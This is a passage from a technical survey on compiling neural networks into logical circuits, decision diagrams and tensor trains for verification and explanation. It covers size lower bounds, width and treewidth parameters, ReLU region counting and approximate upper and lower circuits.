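The typical symptom is memory use that peaks partway through compilation and then falls. Changing the order of the conjunctions can help, as it did when BNNQuanalyst combined each layer in halves. Adding the input region first can also help, as can using a compiler that follows a solver's search and so never builds circuits for partial lists of clauses.

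### Networks that have no small DNNF

All these remedies assume that a small circuit exists. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) studied when one kind of classifier can always be rewritten as another with at most a polynomial increase in size. The classifiers they compared include random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, and boosted trees, whose votes are weighted. Below, "step network" means a multilayer network with step activations and any weights.

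| From | To | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Binarized network | Step network | yes |
| Step network | Binarized network | yes |
| Random forest | Either kind of network | yes |
| Either kind of network | Random forest or boosted trees | no |
| Random forest | DNNF | no |
| DNNF | Random forest or boosted trees | no |
| DNNF | Either kind of network | yes |

Every "yes" in the table also comes with a polynomial-time algorithm. A binarized network is already a step network, so the first translation is trivial. The reverse takes three steps:

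1. Replace large weights with small whole numbers, at the cost of extra neurons.
2. Replace each connection of weight w with |w| paths through copied neurons, using only weights of +1 and −1.
3. Connect every neuron to the whole next layer, since a binarized network can't have weights of 0. Each neuron gets a twin. Where there should be no connection, the two get opposite weights and cancel out. Elsewhere they get the same weight, and the receiving neuron's threshold doubles. (The inputs can't have twins, so they need an extra layer instead.)

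De Colnet and Marquis warn that this translation may be impractical because step 1 can add many layers. But the translation shows that binarized networks can represent anything step networks can, with only a polynomial increase in size. A single binarized neuron is easy to compile, but this advantage doesn't carry over to whole networks.

The conclusion about compilation follows from a chain of translations:

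1. Bova, Capelli, Mengel and Slivovsky proved that some lists of O(n) clauses over n variables have no DNNF with fewer than 2^Ω(n) gates.
2. Any list of m clauses can become a random forest. One small tree per clause votes +1 if the clause is true and −1 otherwise, and m more trees always vote −1. The forest outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 0, which happens only when every clause is true.
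3. A random forest can become a step network. An and-gate is a neuron that needs both of its inputs, an or-gate is one that needs at least one, and a final neuron adds up the votes.
4. A step network can become a binarized network.

Some binarized networks have no polynomial-size DNNF, because otherwise the clause lists in step 1 would all have one. These networks therefore have no polynomial-size d-DNNF, SDD or OBDD either. For step networks, we can replace the forest with one hidden neuron per clause and an output neuron that fires only when all of them fire, so a single hidden layer is enough to make the compiled circuit grow exponentially.

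The notation 2^Ω(n) means at least 2^(cn) for some fixed positive c, once n is large. If c were 0.1, the lower bound for a network with 100 inputs would be only about a thousand gates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular small network is impossible to compile.

### Parity

Parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are on, explains two of the "no" entries in the table. An OBDD for parity needs at most two decision nodes per level, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", which makes 199 for 100 inputs. A step network needs two layers of O(n) neurons, but boosted trees need exponential size. De Colnet and Marquis derive this from Goldmann's theorem that a threshold gate fed by and-gates needs at least ¼ × (4/3)^(n/2) and-gates to compute parity when n is large. At n = 200, the formula gives about 780 billion and-gates.

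A function can therefore be very hard for one kind of classifier and still have a tiny circuit. Zhang and colleagues' most robust network was one of the easier ones to compile, but a function doesn't have to be robust to have a small circuit. Parity has one, and it is as fragile as a function can be because flipping any input bit changes the output.

### Narrow networks and tensor trains

Some restrictions on a network guarantee a compact result. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, compile binarized networks into tensor trains. A tensor train stores one matrix for each value of each variable. To evaluate it, we pick the matrix that matches each variable's value and multiply the chosen matrices in order. The first matrix has a single row and the last has a single column, so the product is one number.

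For parity, the matrix for "off" leaves a pair of numbers unchanged, and the matrix for "on" swaps them. We start with (1, 0), apply one matrix per input, and read the second number, which is 1 exactly when the number of swaps is odd. To count the inputs that give 1, we add each variable's two matrices before multiplying the sums.

The largest matrix dimension in a tensor train is called its rank. With d variables, n values per variable and rank r, the train stores at most about d × n × r² numbers. An OBDD with at most r different subfunctions after each variable converts directly into a train of rank r. A tensor train can also contain fractions and negative numbers, so it is more general than a logical circuit and sometimes smaller. But it can blow up in the same way, because conjoining two trains multiplies their ranks.

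Marzouk and colleagues' compilation takes O(R^W · poly) time. W is the network's width, the number of neurons in its widest layer. R is the cardinality parameter, the number of true statements a neuron needs to output 1. The poly factor is polynomial in the depth D and the number of inputs.

A simple argument shows where a term like R^W comes from. Read the inputs one at a time and keep a running count for each neuron in the first hidden layer. Counts above R make no difference, so each neuron has R + 1 possible counts and W neurons have at most (R + 1)^W combinations. After the last input, the counts determine the first layer's outputs, and these determine everything in the later layers. Extra layers therefore don't add any combinations. (Marzouk and colleagues' own construction turns each layer into a grid of small tensors and merges the grids from the last layer backwards.)

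The values of R^W show how quickly width becomes a problem:

| Width W | R = 3 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 100,000 | 310 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10 billion | 10^17 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10^20 | 10^34 |
| 100 | 10^48 | 10^100 | 10^170 |

Without a bias or normalization, a binarized neuron needs about half of its statements to be true. For the network that ran out of time, with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons, R would be about 32 and R^W about 10^15. For 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, R^W would be about 10^170, which is worse than listing all of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs. Jia and Rinard found that keeping R small during training makes binarized networks easier to verify, and judging by the table, this could help compilation too.

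Marzouk and colleagues state their results in the language of parameterized complexity, which separates the input size n from a chosen parameter k:

- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if it takes time g(k) × n^c, where c doesn't depend on k. With g(k) = 2^k, c = 1, n = 784 and k = 5, this is about 25,000 steps.
- A problem is in XP if it takes time n^(g(k)). This is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent can grow with k. With g(k) = k and the same n and k, this is about 3 × 10^14 steps.
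- A problem is para-NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when k is a constant, so a small k doesn't help.

Computing exact SHAP scores for binarized networks is para-NP-hard when the parameter is depth, because even one hidden layer can encode any list of clauses. The problem is in XP when the parameter is the width W. R can be as large as the number of inputs n, so R^W can be as large as n^W. When both W and R are parameters, the problem is FPT. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that width is the main bottleneck, not depth.

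This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that 200 hidden neurons in four blocks of 50 were easier to compile than 100 in one layer. But R^W is still extremely large at width 50, so the theorem can't explain why that compilation succeeded. The small input region probably mattered more.

### Sparse connections and treewidth

A wide network can also be manageable if its connections are sparse, as measured by treewidth. Treewidth is defined by covering the network's graph with overlapping groups of nodes, arranged in a tree. Every two connected nodes must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given node must form one connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, using the cover that makes the largest group as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1, while a layer of W neurons that all read the same n inputs has a treewidth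 equal to the smaller of W and n.

Amarilli, Monet and Senellart (2017) proved in *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation* that any logical circuit of treewidth k can be compiled into a d-DNNF that follows a vtree. Given a suitable cover, compilation takes time proportional to the size of the cover times slightly more than 2^(4k). At k = 10, that factor is about a trillion, so the guarantee is useful only for very small treewidths.

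*Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar guarantee for some lists of constraints. The method encodes the constraints as clauses and then compiles the clauses into a d-DNNF. Each constraint must have a fixed number of states once some of its variables are set. A parity constraint has two states, "odd still needed" and "even still needed". A cardinality constraint that requires at least R true statements has R + 1, one for each count from 0 to R. A neuron adds an output variable to a cardinality constraint, which at most doubles the number of states, so the method covers binarized networks whose thresholds are small constants. The running time is 2^(O(k)) times a polynomial, where k is the treewidth of the graph that links each constraint to its variables. The constant hidden by the O grows with the number of states. For some of these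 constraints, the paper also gives a faster algorithm that counts solutions without compilation.

Low treewidth probably helps explain why Shi and colleagues' circuits are small. In their digit classifiers, each first-layer neuron takes nine pixels as input and shares only a few of them with its neighbors. By a rough count, a sweep through the image requires tracking at most about 20 neurons and pixels at a time, compared with 100 or more for a dense layer of 100 neurons.

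A circuit can be small even when the treewidth is large. For example, a wide, dense network that outputs 1 for every input compiles to a single node. But Amarilli and colleagues proved lower bounds for all lists of short clauses without negations in which each variable appears in only a few clauses. Every SDD for such a formula has size exponential in the treewidth, and every OBDD has size exponential in the pathwidth, which is defined like treewidth but with the groups arranged in a line. Most other lower bounds cover only specially chosen formulas.

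A few variables may also account for most of the connections. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an algorithm that looks for k variables such that fixing their values in any way leaves clauses whose graph has no cycles. A compiler could then split the problem into 2^k easy cases and join the results with deterministic or-gates. However, the search takes time 2^(2^(O(k))) multiplied by the length of the formula. Even with a hidden constant of 1, this factor is about four billion at k = 5.

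### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions

Lower bounds on circuit size are usually unconditional, so they would hold even if P equaled NP. Limits on running time usually depend on an assumption:

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Some binarized networks have no polynomial-size DNNF | none |
| Boosted trees for parity have exponential size | none |
| Random lists of two-literal clauses in the middle range have exponential OBDDs | none |
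| No polynomial-time algorithm compiles every neuron | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial-time algorithm computes exact SHAP scores for all binarized networks with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP |
| No FPT algorithm, with treewidth as the parameter, compiles arbitrary constraints into d-DNNFs | FPT ≠ W[1] |

W[1] is a class of parameterized problems that includes finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph. The assumption that W[1] differs from FPT is similar to P ≠ NP, and neither has been proved.

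The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the stronger assumption that deciding satisfiability for three-literal clauses (3-SAT) takes at least 2^(cn) time for some positive c. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. Its running time is 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) times a polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found and which also counts solutions.

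Results that assumed ETH have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. Some need only a different justification. Siam argues that a substantially faster backdoor algorithm would solve 3-SAT even faster than the new algorithms do.

The refutation makes no practical difference to compilation. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Fortnow adds that it doesn't speed up subset sum, a problem closely related to number partitioning. The best algorithms for subset sum still take about 2^(n/2) time, much like Chan and Darwiche's method for a neuron with real weights.

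In theory, however, counting solutions can now be faster than compiling. Some lists of two-literal clauses without negations have treewidth proportional to n, even though each variable appears in only a few clauses. By Amarilli and colleagues' bound, every SDD for such a list has size 2^Ω(n). The new algorithms count the list's solutions in 2^o(n) time, which for large enough n is less than the time needed to write out the SDD.

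### What trained networks need

Theorems about the worst case don't tell us how large a circuit a trained network needs, since training may never produce the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues' results for networks compiled over all possible inputs give some direct evidence. We can compare their diagrams with the largest that any ten functions of the same number of inputs could require, using the limits on subfunctions described earlier:

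| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Nodes in all ten diagrams | Largest possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 16,834 | 84,000 | 20% |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 19,535 | 84,000 | 23% |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 5,071,376 | 22 million | 23% |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 153,448,311 | 43 billion | 0.4% |

In the first three networks, the first hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, and the compiled diagrams were not much smaller than the worst possible function would require. In the last network, that layer has 15 neurons for 36 inputs, and the diagrams were a far smaller fraction of the maximum. We would expect this if width is the bottleneck, but four networks with test accuracies between 15% and 34% are weak evidence about networks people would want to use.

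Shi and colleagues' classifiers were accurate, sparsely connected and much easier to compile. But one of them needed a circuit six times as large as another with the same layout. Bounds based on width, depth or treewidth can't explain this difference, because they are the same for both classifiers.

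## Networks with real-valued inputs: decision diagrams with linear tests

The circuits so far have 0/1 inputs. A network that steers a car or balances a pole takes positions and speeds as inputs, and rounding these to a few levels can change its decisions. If the network uses ReLU activations, we can build an exact decision diagram without rounding the inputs. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its inputs and output are continuous, but it has only two states, on and off, and a diagram can branch on those.

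### Why the input space splits into polyhedra

Suppose we fix which neurons are on. An "on" neuron outputs its sum unchanged, and an "off" neuron outputs 0. Every neuron then computes an affine function of the network's inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant), and so does the whole network.

The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off neurons form a polyhedron, which is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities (with two inputs, a polygon). A first-layer neuron is on when an affine function of the inputs is positive, which is a linear inequality. Among inputs that share a first-layer pattern, the second layer's sums are affine too, so its neurons add more linear inequalities. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for ReLU and similar activations, and extends the method to convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

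Verification is easy within one polyhedron. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that it reduces to linear programming, which takes polynomial time, if every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged. For ReLU networks in general, verification is NP-hard because of the number of polyhedra.

### A network with two inputs and two neurons

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, use a tiny network that computes the distance |x − y|. One hidden neuron has the sum x − y, the other has y − x, and the output adds the two neurons' signals. Testing the neurons in turn gives four paths:

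| x − y ≥ 0? | y − x ≥ 0? | Leaf | Inputs that follow the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x − y | x greater than y |
| no | yes | y − x | y greater than x |
| yes | yes | 0 | x equal to y |
| no | no | 0 | none |

No input can follow the last path. It requires x − y < 0 and y − x < 0, and adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0.

The tree also simplifies. If x − y is negative, y − x must be positive, so the second test is unnecessary. If x − y is at least 0, the second test matters only when x equals y, and the leaf x − y gives 0 in that case anyway. The simplified tree has one test and two leaves. It outputs x − y if x − y ≥ 0, and y − x otherwise.

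Comparing the output with 0.5 gives a yes-or-no decision. The leaf x − y becomes the test x − y ≥ 0.5, and the leaf y − x becomes y − x ≥ 0.5. The diagram now has three tests and the leaves 0 and 1. It computes parity when x and y are each 0 or 1, and it also gives an exact answer for every input in between.

### Typed affine decision structures

Schlüter and colleagues call such diagrams typed affine decision structures (TADS). Each test is a linear inequality and each leaf is an affine function. "Typed" means that the numbers of inputs and outputs must match wherever two structures join. The construction goes through the network layer by layer:

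1. A layer's weighted sums become a single leaf.
2. A ReLU on one signal becomes a test of whether that signal is at least 0. One leaf keeps all the signals, and the other sets the tested signal to 0.
3. To join two structures, put a copy of the second under every leaf of the first. Then substitute the leaf's affine function into the copy, so that its tests refer to the network's original inputs.

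In the example, the first layer's leaf is the pair (x − y, y − x). Substituting it into the test "is the first signal at least 0?" gives x − y ≥ 0.

Joining structures can multiply their sizes. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) counts 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes in the full tree for a single hidden layer of d neurons, or seven nodes for the example. Schlüter and colleagues shrink the structure by removing any test whose answer already follows from the earlier tests on every path to it, which they check with a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic. They also merge nodes that compute the same function, though their program finds these heuristically and may miss some.

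Two networks can be compared by subtraction. We put a copy of one structure under every leaf of the other and subtract the affine functions where they meet. The result is 0 everywhere exactly when the networks agree, and otherwise it shows where they differ and by how much. This takes time at most proportional to the product of the two structures' region counts. To ignore differences of up to ε between outputs f and g, we compute

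ReLU(f − g − ε) + ReLU(g − f − ε)

Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two networks they had trained to compute parity on the corners of the unit square. The networks had the same layout but different training settings. The structure for the difference was about twice as large as that for either network. With ε at 0.3, eight regions remained, all near the center of the square, where the training task doesn't determine the answer. As yes-or-no classifiers, however, the networks agreed in the center and differed mainly along the borders between the classes. When the decisions are what matter, it is therefore better to compare them directly than to compare the raw outputs.

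For networks with one output per class, *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) adds a small structure that compares the outputs two at a time and keeps the larger. After substitution, the structure's tests are the boundaries between classes, and its leaves are class labels.

### Decision trees for controllers

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, build a tree for networks that choose one of a few actions. Their algorithm avoids impossible branches from the start. At each node, it does the following:

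1. Look for a neuron that is on for some of the inputs that reach the node and off for others. If there is one, test it.
2. If there is none, look for two actions that can each have the highest score, and test which score is higher.
3. If only one action can win, make the node a leaf with that action.

Each of these checks is a linear program. The finished tree makes the same decision as the network on every input.

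The researchers tested the method on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must get up a hill, and the network's inputs are the car's position and speed. In CartPole, a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and the network has four inputs. Every transformation took less than a minute. The trees grew faster with network size for CartPole, which the researchers attribute to its extra inputs.

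Verifying a controller means following it over many time steps. A formula for T steps contains T copies of the controller, so a simpler description is valuable. For the smallest MountainCar network, with one hidden neuron, the tree has three leaves. With a limit of 60,000 seconds, the solver could handle 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree. For CartPole, it could handle at most ten steps with either.

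A second method computes a box that contains every state the system can reach after a step or two, then starts again from that box. The boxes are slightly too large and the excess builds up, so this method may fail to prove a property that is true. With this method, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25. The speedup was larger for networks with more layers. The researchers used their own solver for both, so these results don't show that verifying the tree is faster than using a specialized network verifier. The tree takes longer to run as the network gets deeper, so Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree and deploying the network.

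### Why Boolean queries do not carry over

Every path in an OBDD has some input that follows it, because no path tests the same variable twice. A reduced OBDD that contains the terminal 1 is therefore satisfiable. Linear tests, however, share the same inputs, so the answer to one can determine the answer to another.

Suppose we want to know whether the distance classifier can output 1 when x and y both lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Its diagram has two paths to 1, but no input in that range can follow either. One requires x to exceed y by 0.5, which would make x at least 0.8, and the other requires y to exceed x by 0.5. To discover this, we need a linear program for each path, with the network's inputs as its variables and the path's tests as its constraints. Merging nodes doesn't remove this work, because a diagram can have exponentially more paths than nodes.

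If we treat each test as a Boolean variable in an ordinary circuit, a model count can include impossible settings, just as it includes impossible brightness codes. For example, if P is the test x − y ≥ 0.5 and Q is the test y − x ≥ 0.5, the formula "P or Q" has three satisfying settings, but the one that makes both tests true is impossible.

Counting inputs makes little sense when there are infinitely many, so we measure volume instead. On the unit square, the distance classifier outputs 1 on two triangles of area 1/8 each, which together cover a quarter of the square. With more inputs, we have to add up the volumes of many polyhedra. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of even one polyhedron from its inequalities is #P-hard, although randomized methods can approximate it. The simple pass that multiplies at and-gates no longer works, because the inequalities on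 a path share inputs, so the circuit isn't decomposable.

The structures also lose the OBDD's unique form, so they lose the quick equivalence test that relies on it. Schlüter and colleagues explain that the tests in later layers depend on the pattern in earlier ones and almost never coincide. Forcing all the tests into one fixed order would typically make the diagram's size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

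### How fast the regions multiply

With m neurons that can each be on or off, there are 2^m patterns, but most are impossible if the network has few inputs. In a space with n dimensions, m flat boundaries create at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m boundaries. For two lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The example network has only two regions because its lines coincide.

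Wei and colleagues count the regions that actually occur. Their program starts in one region, uses linear programming to find which boundaries it can cross, and continues until it has visited every region in a chosen box. These are the results for one layer of 64 neurons, trained on small synthetic datasets:

| Inputs | Regions found | Upper limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 742 | 2,081 | 36% |
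| 3 | 15,800 | 43,745 | 36% |
| 4 | 188,312 | 679,121 | 28% |
| 5 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 | 26% |

Each extra input multiplied the number of regions by more than ten. Trained networks came fairly close to the limit here, so we can't rely on training to keep the number of regions in a single layer small. The work grows even faster than the number of regions, since the program may have to check each region against every boundary. For the last row, it could have to solve about 138 million linear programs.

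Each further layer can split every existing region again, so the layers' limits multiply. Chang and colleagues' bound on tree size is therefore polynomial in the network's width but exponential in its number of inputs and its depth. For their MountainCar network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the bound is about 2.2 million nodes, compared with 2^64 possible patterns. The bound can be far too high for deeper networks. Wei and colleagues found 2.3 million regions in a network with four inputs and four layers of 32 neurons, while multiplying the layers' limits gives about 3 × 10^18.

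Design choices also affect the number of regions. Wei and colleagues counted 21,263 regions after training in networks with two inputs and four skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. They counted 7,026 without the skip connections.

### The largest networks so far

The number of inputs limits these methods more than the number of neurons. With two inputs, Wei and colleagues counted regions in networks with up to ten layers of 64 neurons. For image networks, they varied only two inputs at a time. With 784 pixels and 64 neurons, the formula above gives the full 2^64, so the number of inputs no longer reduces the count.

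Nolte and colleagues tried to make digit images manageable by compressing them with principal component analysis, which replaces the 784 pixels with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. The compression becomes part of the deployed classifier, so a guarantee about the sums implies one about the pixels. If no pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1, none of the first six sums changes by more than about 0.3.

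Nolte and colleagues trained networks with five layers of ten neurons and compiled each for a region around one image. With two sums, the structure had 51 nodes, but the classifier was only 46% accurate. With six, the structure had about 4,600 nodes and the classifier was 74% accurate. The same network was 91% accurate without compression, and reaching 90% with compression would take dozens of sums. If the structures kept growing at this rate, they would be far too large to build. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales less well than leading network verifiers.

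Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, report much better scaling. On three small tabular datasets, their method's running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with the power 19 for an exact method from 2020. From this trend, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert and need 31 to 630 GB of memory.

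The tree contains only the paths that training examples follow, so it can't have more paths than there are examples. It agrees exactly with the network on any input whose activation pattern appeared in training, unlike a tree that only imitates the network. But an input with a new pattern has no path. The program can add one when such an input turns up, which is enough for explaining individual decisions, but a verifier has to cover those inputs in advance.

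## Accepting an approximate circuit

When the exact circuit is too large to build, a smaller one that sometimes disagrees with the network may still be useful. The table shows what we can prove with such a circuit if it is meant to output 1 on violations, the inputs on which the network makes a forbidden decision:

| What we know about the circuit | What it gives us on the number of violations | Can it prove that there are none? |
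|---|---|---|
| It is wrong on at most a known share of all inputs | a lower and an upper limit | no |
| It outputs 1 on every violation, and perhaps on other inputs | an upper limit | yes |
| It outputs 1 only on violations, but may miss some | a lower limit | no |
| It agreed with the network on most test inputs | an estimate | no |

### A known share of wrong inputs

Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a circuit is wrong on at most 0.1% of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 1,049. If the circuit counts 5,000 violations, the network has between 3,951 and 6,049. This range may be precise enough for a regulator estimating how many kinds of applicant a loan network treats wrongly. The count also proves that violations exist, because at most 1,049 of the 5,000 can be false.

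If the circuit has no violations, however, the network may still have about 1,049. Suppose the network must approve everyone with a certain combination of ten characteristics. Only 2^10 = 1,024 inputs have that combination, so the network could refuse all of them while the circuit approves them, and the circuit would still be within its error limit. A lower error rate doesn't solve the problem for larger networks. With 100 input variables, an error rate of one in a trillion still allows the circuit to be wrong on more than 10^18 inputs.

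De Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, distinguish two notions of error. Let f be the exact function, g the approximation, and x an input drawn from a distribution D:

- g is a weak ε-approximation of f if Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε.
- g is a strong ε-approximation of f if Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε × Pr[f(x) = 1].

If all inputs are equally likely, a weak approximation can be wrong on up to ε × 2^n inputs, while a strong one can be wrong on at most ε times the number of inputs for which f outputs 1.

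A weak approximation is trivial to find when f rarely outputs 1. If f outputs 1 on 1,024 of the 2^20 inputs, a circuit that always outputs 0 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. More generally, de Colnet and Mengel show that if f outputs 1 on at most 2^(αn) inputs, with α below 1, the constant 0 is a weak ε-approximation as soon as n exceeds log₂(1/ε)/(1 − α). Extra variables make solutions an even smaller fraction of all assignments. The clause list for Zhang and colleagues' 100-input network has about 718,000 variables but at most 5,051 solutions, one for each image in the region, so the constant 0 is almost perfect by the weak measure even though it is useless.

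The constant 0 can't be a strong approximation, with ε below 1, of any function that sometimes outputs 1, because it misses all of the function's 1s. A strong approximation of the violations would therefore show whether there are any, but a strong approximation of the network's decisions would not. If the network approves half of the 2^20 applicants, a strong 0.1% approximation can still be wrong about 524 of them, and all 524 could be people the rule is meant to protect.

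### What happens when the inputs change

A limit on average error applies only to the distribution D in its definition. Suppose the limit is 0.1% for uniformly random inputs, but real applicants all have the same values for five of the 20 input variables and are uniformly random in the rest. Each of the 2^15 possible inputs is now 32 times as likely, so the error rate can be as high as 3.2%. If applicants share ten values, the factor is 1,024 and the limit exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative. In general, if the limit under D is ε and no input is more than c times as likely as under D, the error rate is at most cε.

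For images, the factor is extremely large, so a circuit could be wrong about every handwritten digit and still have a tiny error rate under the uniform distribution. An attacker who can find inputs the circuit gets wrong can submit only those, making the error rate 100%.

### Circuits that err on only one side

The example neuron from the first section outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and not-C are true, which happens on four of the eight possible inputs. The simpler function "A or B" outputs 1 on those four inputs and two others, so it is an upper circuit. "A and B" outputs 1 on only two of the four and on no other inputs, so it is a lower circuit. The counts for these two circuits are enough to show that the neuron outputs 1 on at least two inputs and at most six.

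We can use the upper circuit to prove that the neuron never outputs 1 under some condition, because the neuron can't output 1 where its upper circuit outputs 0. For example, the upper circuit "A or B" outputs 0 when A and B are both off, so the neuron outputs 0 on every such input. To prove that the neuron never outputs 0 under some condition, we check that the lower circuit always outputs 1 there.

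The drawback is false alarms. For example, "A or B" outputs 1 when A and C are on and B is off, but the neuron outputs 0. We can identify a false alarm by running the neuron on the input that triggered it, but this is infeasible if there are billions of false alarms. In the extreme case, the constant 1 is an upper circuit for every function, so we can't use it to prove anything about a particular neuron.

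### Merging nodes that behave almost alike

An exact OBDD merges two paths only if they always lead to the same decision. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, also merge paths that almost agree. They build on a method that Gopalan and colleagues devised for counting the solutions of knapsack problems. For a single neuron, it works as follows:

1. Start at the bottom level of the diagram and work upwards. For a given running total, compute the probability that the remaining inputs will lead to output 1.
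2. This probability never falls as the total rises. Keep only enough totals that the probability grows by a factor of at most 1 + δ between neighbors, except where a single step already exceeds that factor.
3. Redirect each path to the nearest kept total that is no smaller than its own.

The program finds the totals to keep by binary search, so it never has to build the full diagram.

Suppose ten inputs remain, with 1,024 possible settings. One total leads to output 1 for 500 of those settings, and a slightly larger total does so for 504. With δ at 1%, both paths can use the node for the larger total, because 504 is 0.8% more than 500. The path with the smaller total then gives the wrong answer for four settings.

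These errors compound from level to level, so the probability of output 1 can grow by a factor of up to (1 + δ)^n. To keep the total excess below 1% with 100 inputs, δ has to be about 0.0001. If all inputs are equally likely, each level then needs at most about 1.4 million totals. By comparison, the known limit for an exact diagram with real weights is 2^50 (more than 10^15) nodes at the halfway level.

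The method only rounds totals up, so it produces an upper circuit, which outputs 1 wherever the neuron does. This remains true if the distribution changes. Only the limit on false alarms depends on the distribution. Applying the method to the negated neuron and negating the result gives a lower circuit.

Chubarian and Turán's main theorem covers tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, in which each piece of evidence can depend on one other piece as well as on the class. Each node in the diagram must therefore also record the values of inputs that still affect the weight of a later input. A good variable order keeps the number of these inputs to at most about 2 log₃ n, or eight for 100 inputs, so the diagram has polynomial size. Chubarian and colleagues describe an extension to Bayesian network classifiers of treewidth k, with diagrams of size polynomial in n^k, the number of bits per probability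 and 1/ε. Both results measure error under the input distribution implied by the classifier's probabilities. If those probabilities describe real patients badly, the share of errors among real patients can be much higher.

These theorems don't cover networks with many neurons. Rounding up a hidden neuron isn't safe if a later neuron gives it a negative weight, because the extra 1s then push the later sum down. A compiler could carry both an upper and a lower circuit for every neuron, but the gap between them might widen at each layer. Average errors add up too. If each of 100 hidden neurons is wrong on 0.1% of the network's inputs, the network could be wrong on 10%. (Cutting weights to a few digits, as Shi and colleagues did, comes with no error limit at all, only a test accuracy.)

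### Stopping the compiler early

A compiler that runs out of time has usually already classified many cases as solutions or non-solutions. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen) uses these cases to build two circuits. The lower circuit contains the solutions found so far, and the upper circuit contains everything except the non-solutions found so far.

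Their example is the formula "(not-x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃)", where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on with probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. Suppose the search stops before the last of these cases:

| Case | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ on, x₃ on | true | 0.6435 |
| x₁ on, x₃ off | false | 0.3465 |
| x₁ off, x₂ on | true | 0.0050 |
| x₁ off, x₂ off | not explored | 0.0050 |

The lower circuit gives 0.6435 + 0.0050 = 0.6485. The upper circuit adds the unexplored case and gives 0.6535. The exact probability is 0.65175. The upper circuit is already enough to prove that the formula is never true when x₁ is on and x₃ is off. It isn't enough to show that the formula is false when all three variables are off, although the formula is false in that case.

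Even when the gap is narrow, some quantities computed from the circuits can be far from correct, even in sign. In the lower circuit, raising the probability of x₁ raises the probability of the formula at a rate of 0.15, but in the exact circuit it lowers the formula's probability at a rate of 0.175.

Dierckx and colleagues explore likely cases first, which narrows the gap quickly. This order is better suited to estimating probabilities than to proving that no violation exists, because a violation may be among the unlikely cases left for last. If all 2^20 inputs of a network are equally likely, a gap of 0.005 leaves about 5,243 of them undecided. The researchers designed the method for learning from logical constraints and tested it on formulas from Bayesian networks. On one of three datasets, compiling each formula for 50 seconds led to a mean test error of 0.003, compared with 0.044 when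 training only on formulas that compiled fully within ten minutes. On another dataset, using the lower circuit alone worked better than using both circuits.

We can also get an upper circuit by leaving out some of the clauses, since removing a condition never removes a solution. *DivKC*, by Zeyen, Tit and colleagues, chooses a set P of variables and builds two circuits. The first keeps only the clauses that mention at least one variable outside P. The second describes which settings of P can be extended to a full solution. For "(a or b) and (c or d) and (a or c)", with P consisting of a and c, the first circuit drops "a or c" and has nine solutions. The second is just "a or c", which has three. The formula has eight solutions, and in general its count is at least the second circuit's and at most the first's. Either circuit can prove that no solution contains a given combination of values.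 Here the second proves that no solution has a and c both off, which the first can't prove because it accepts the input with only b and d on. Only the first proves that no solution has a and b both off.

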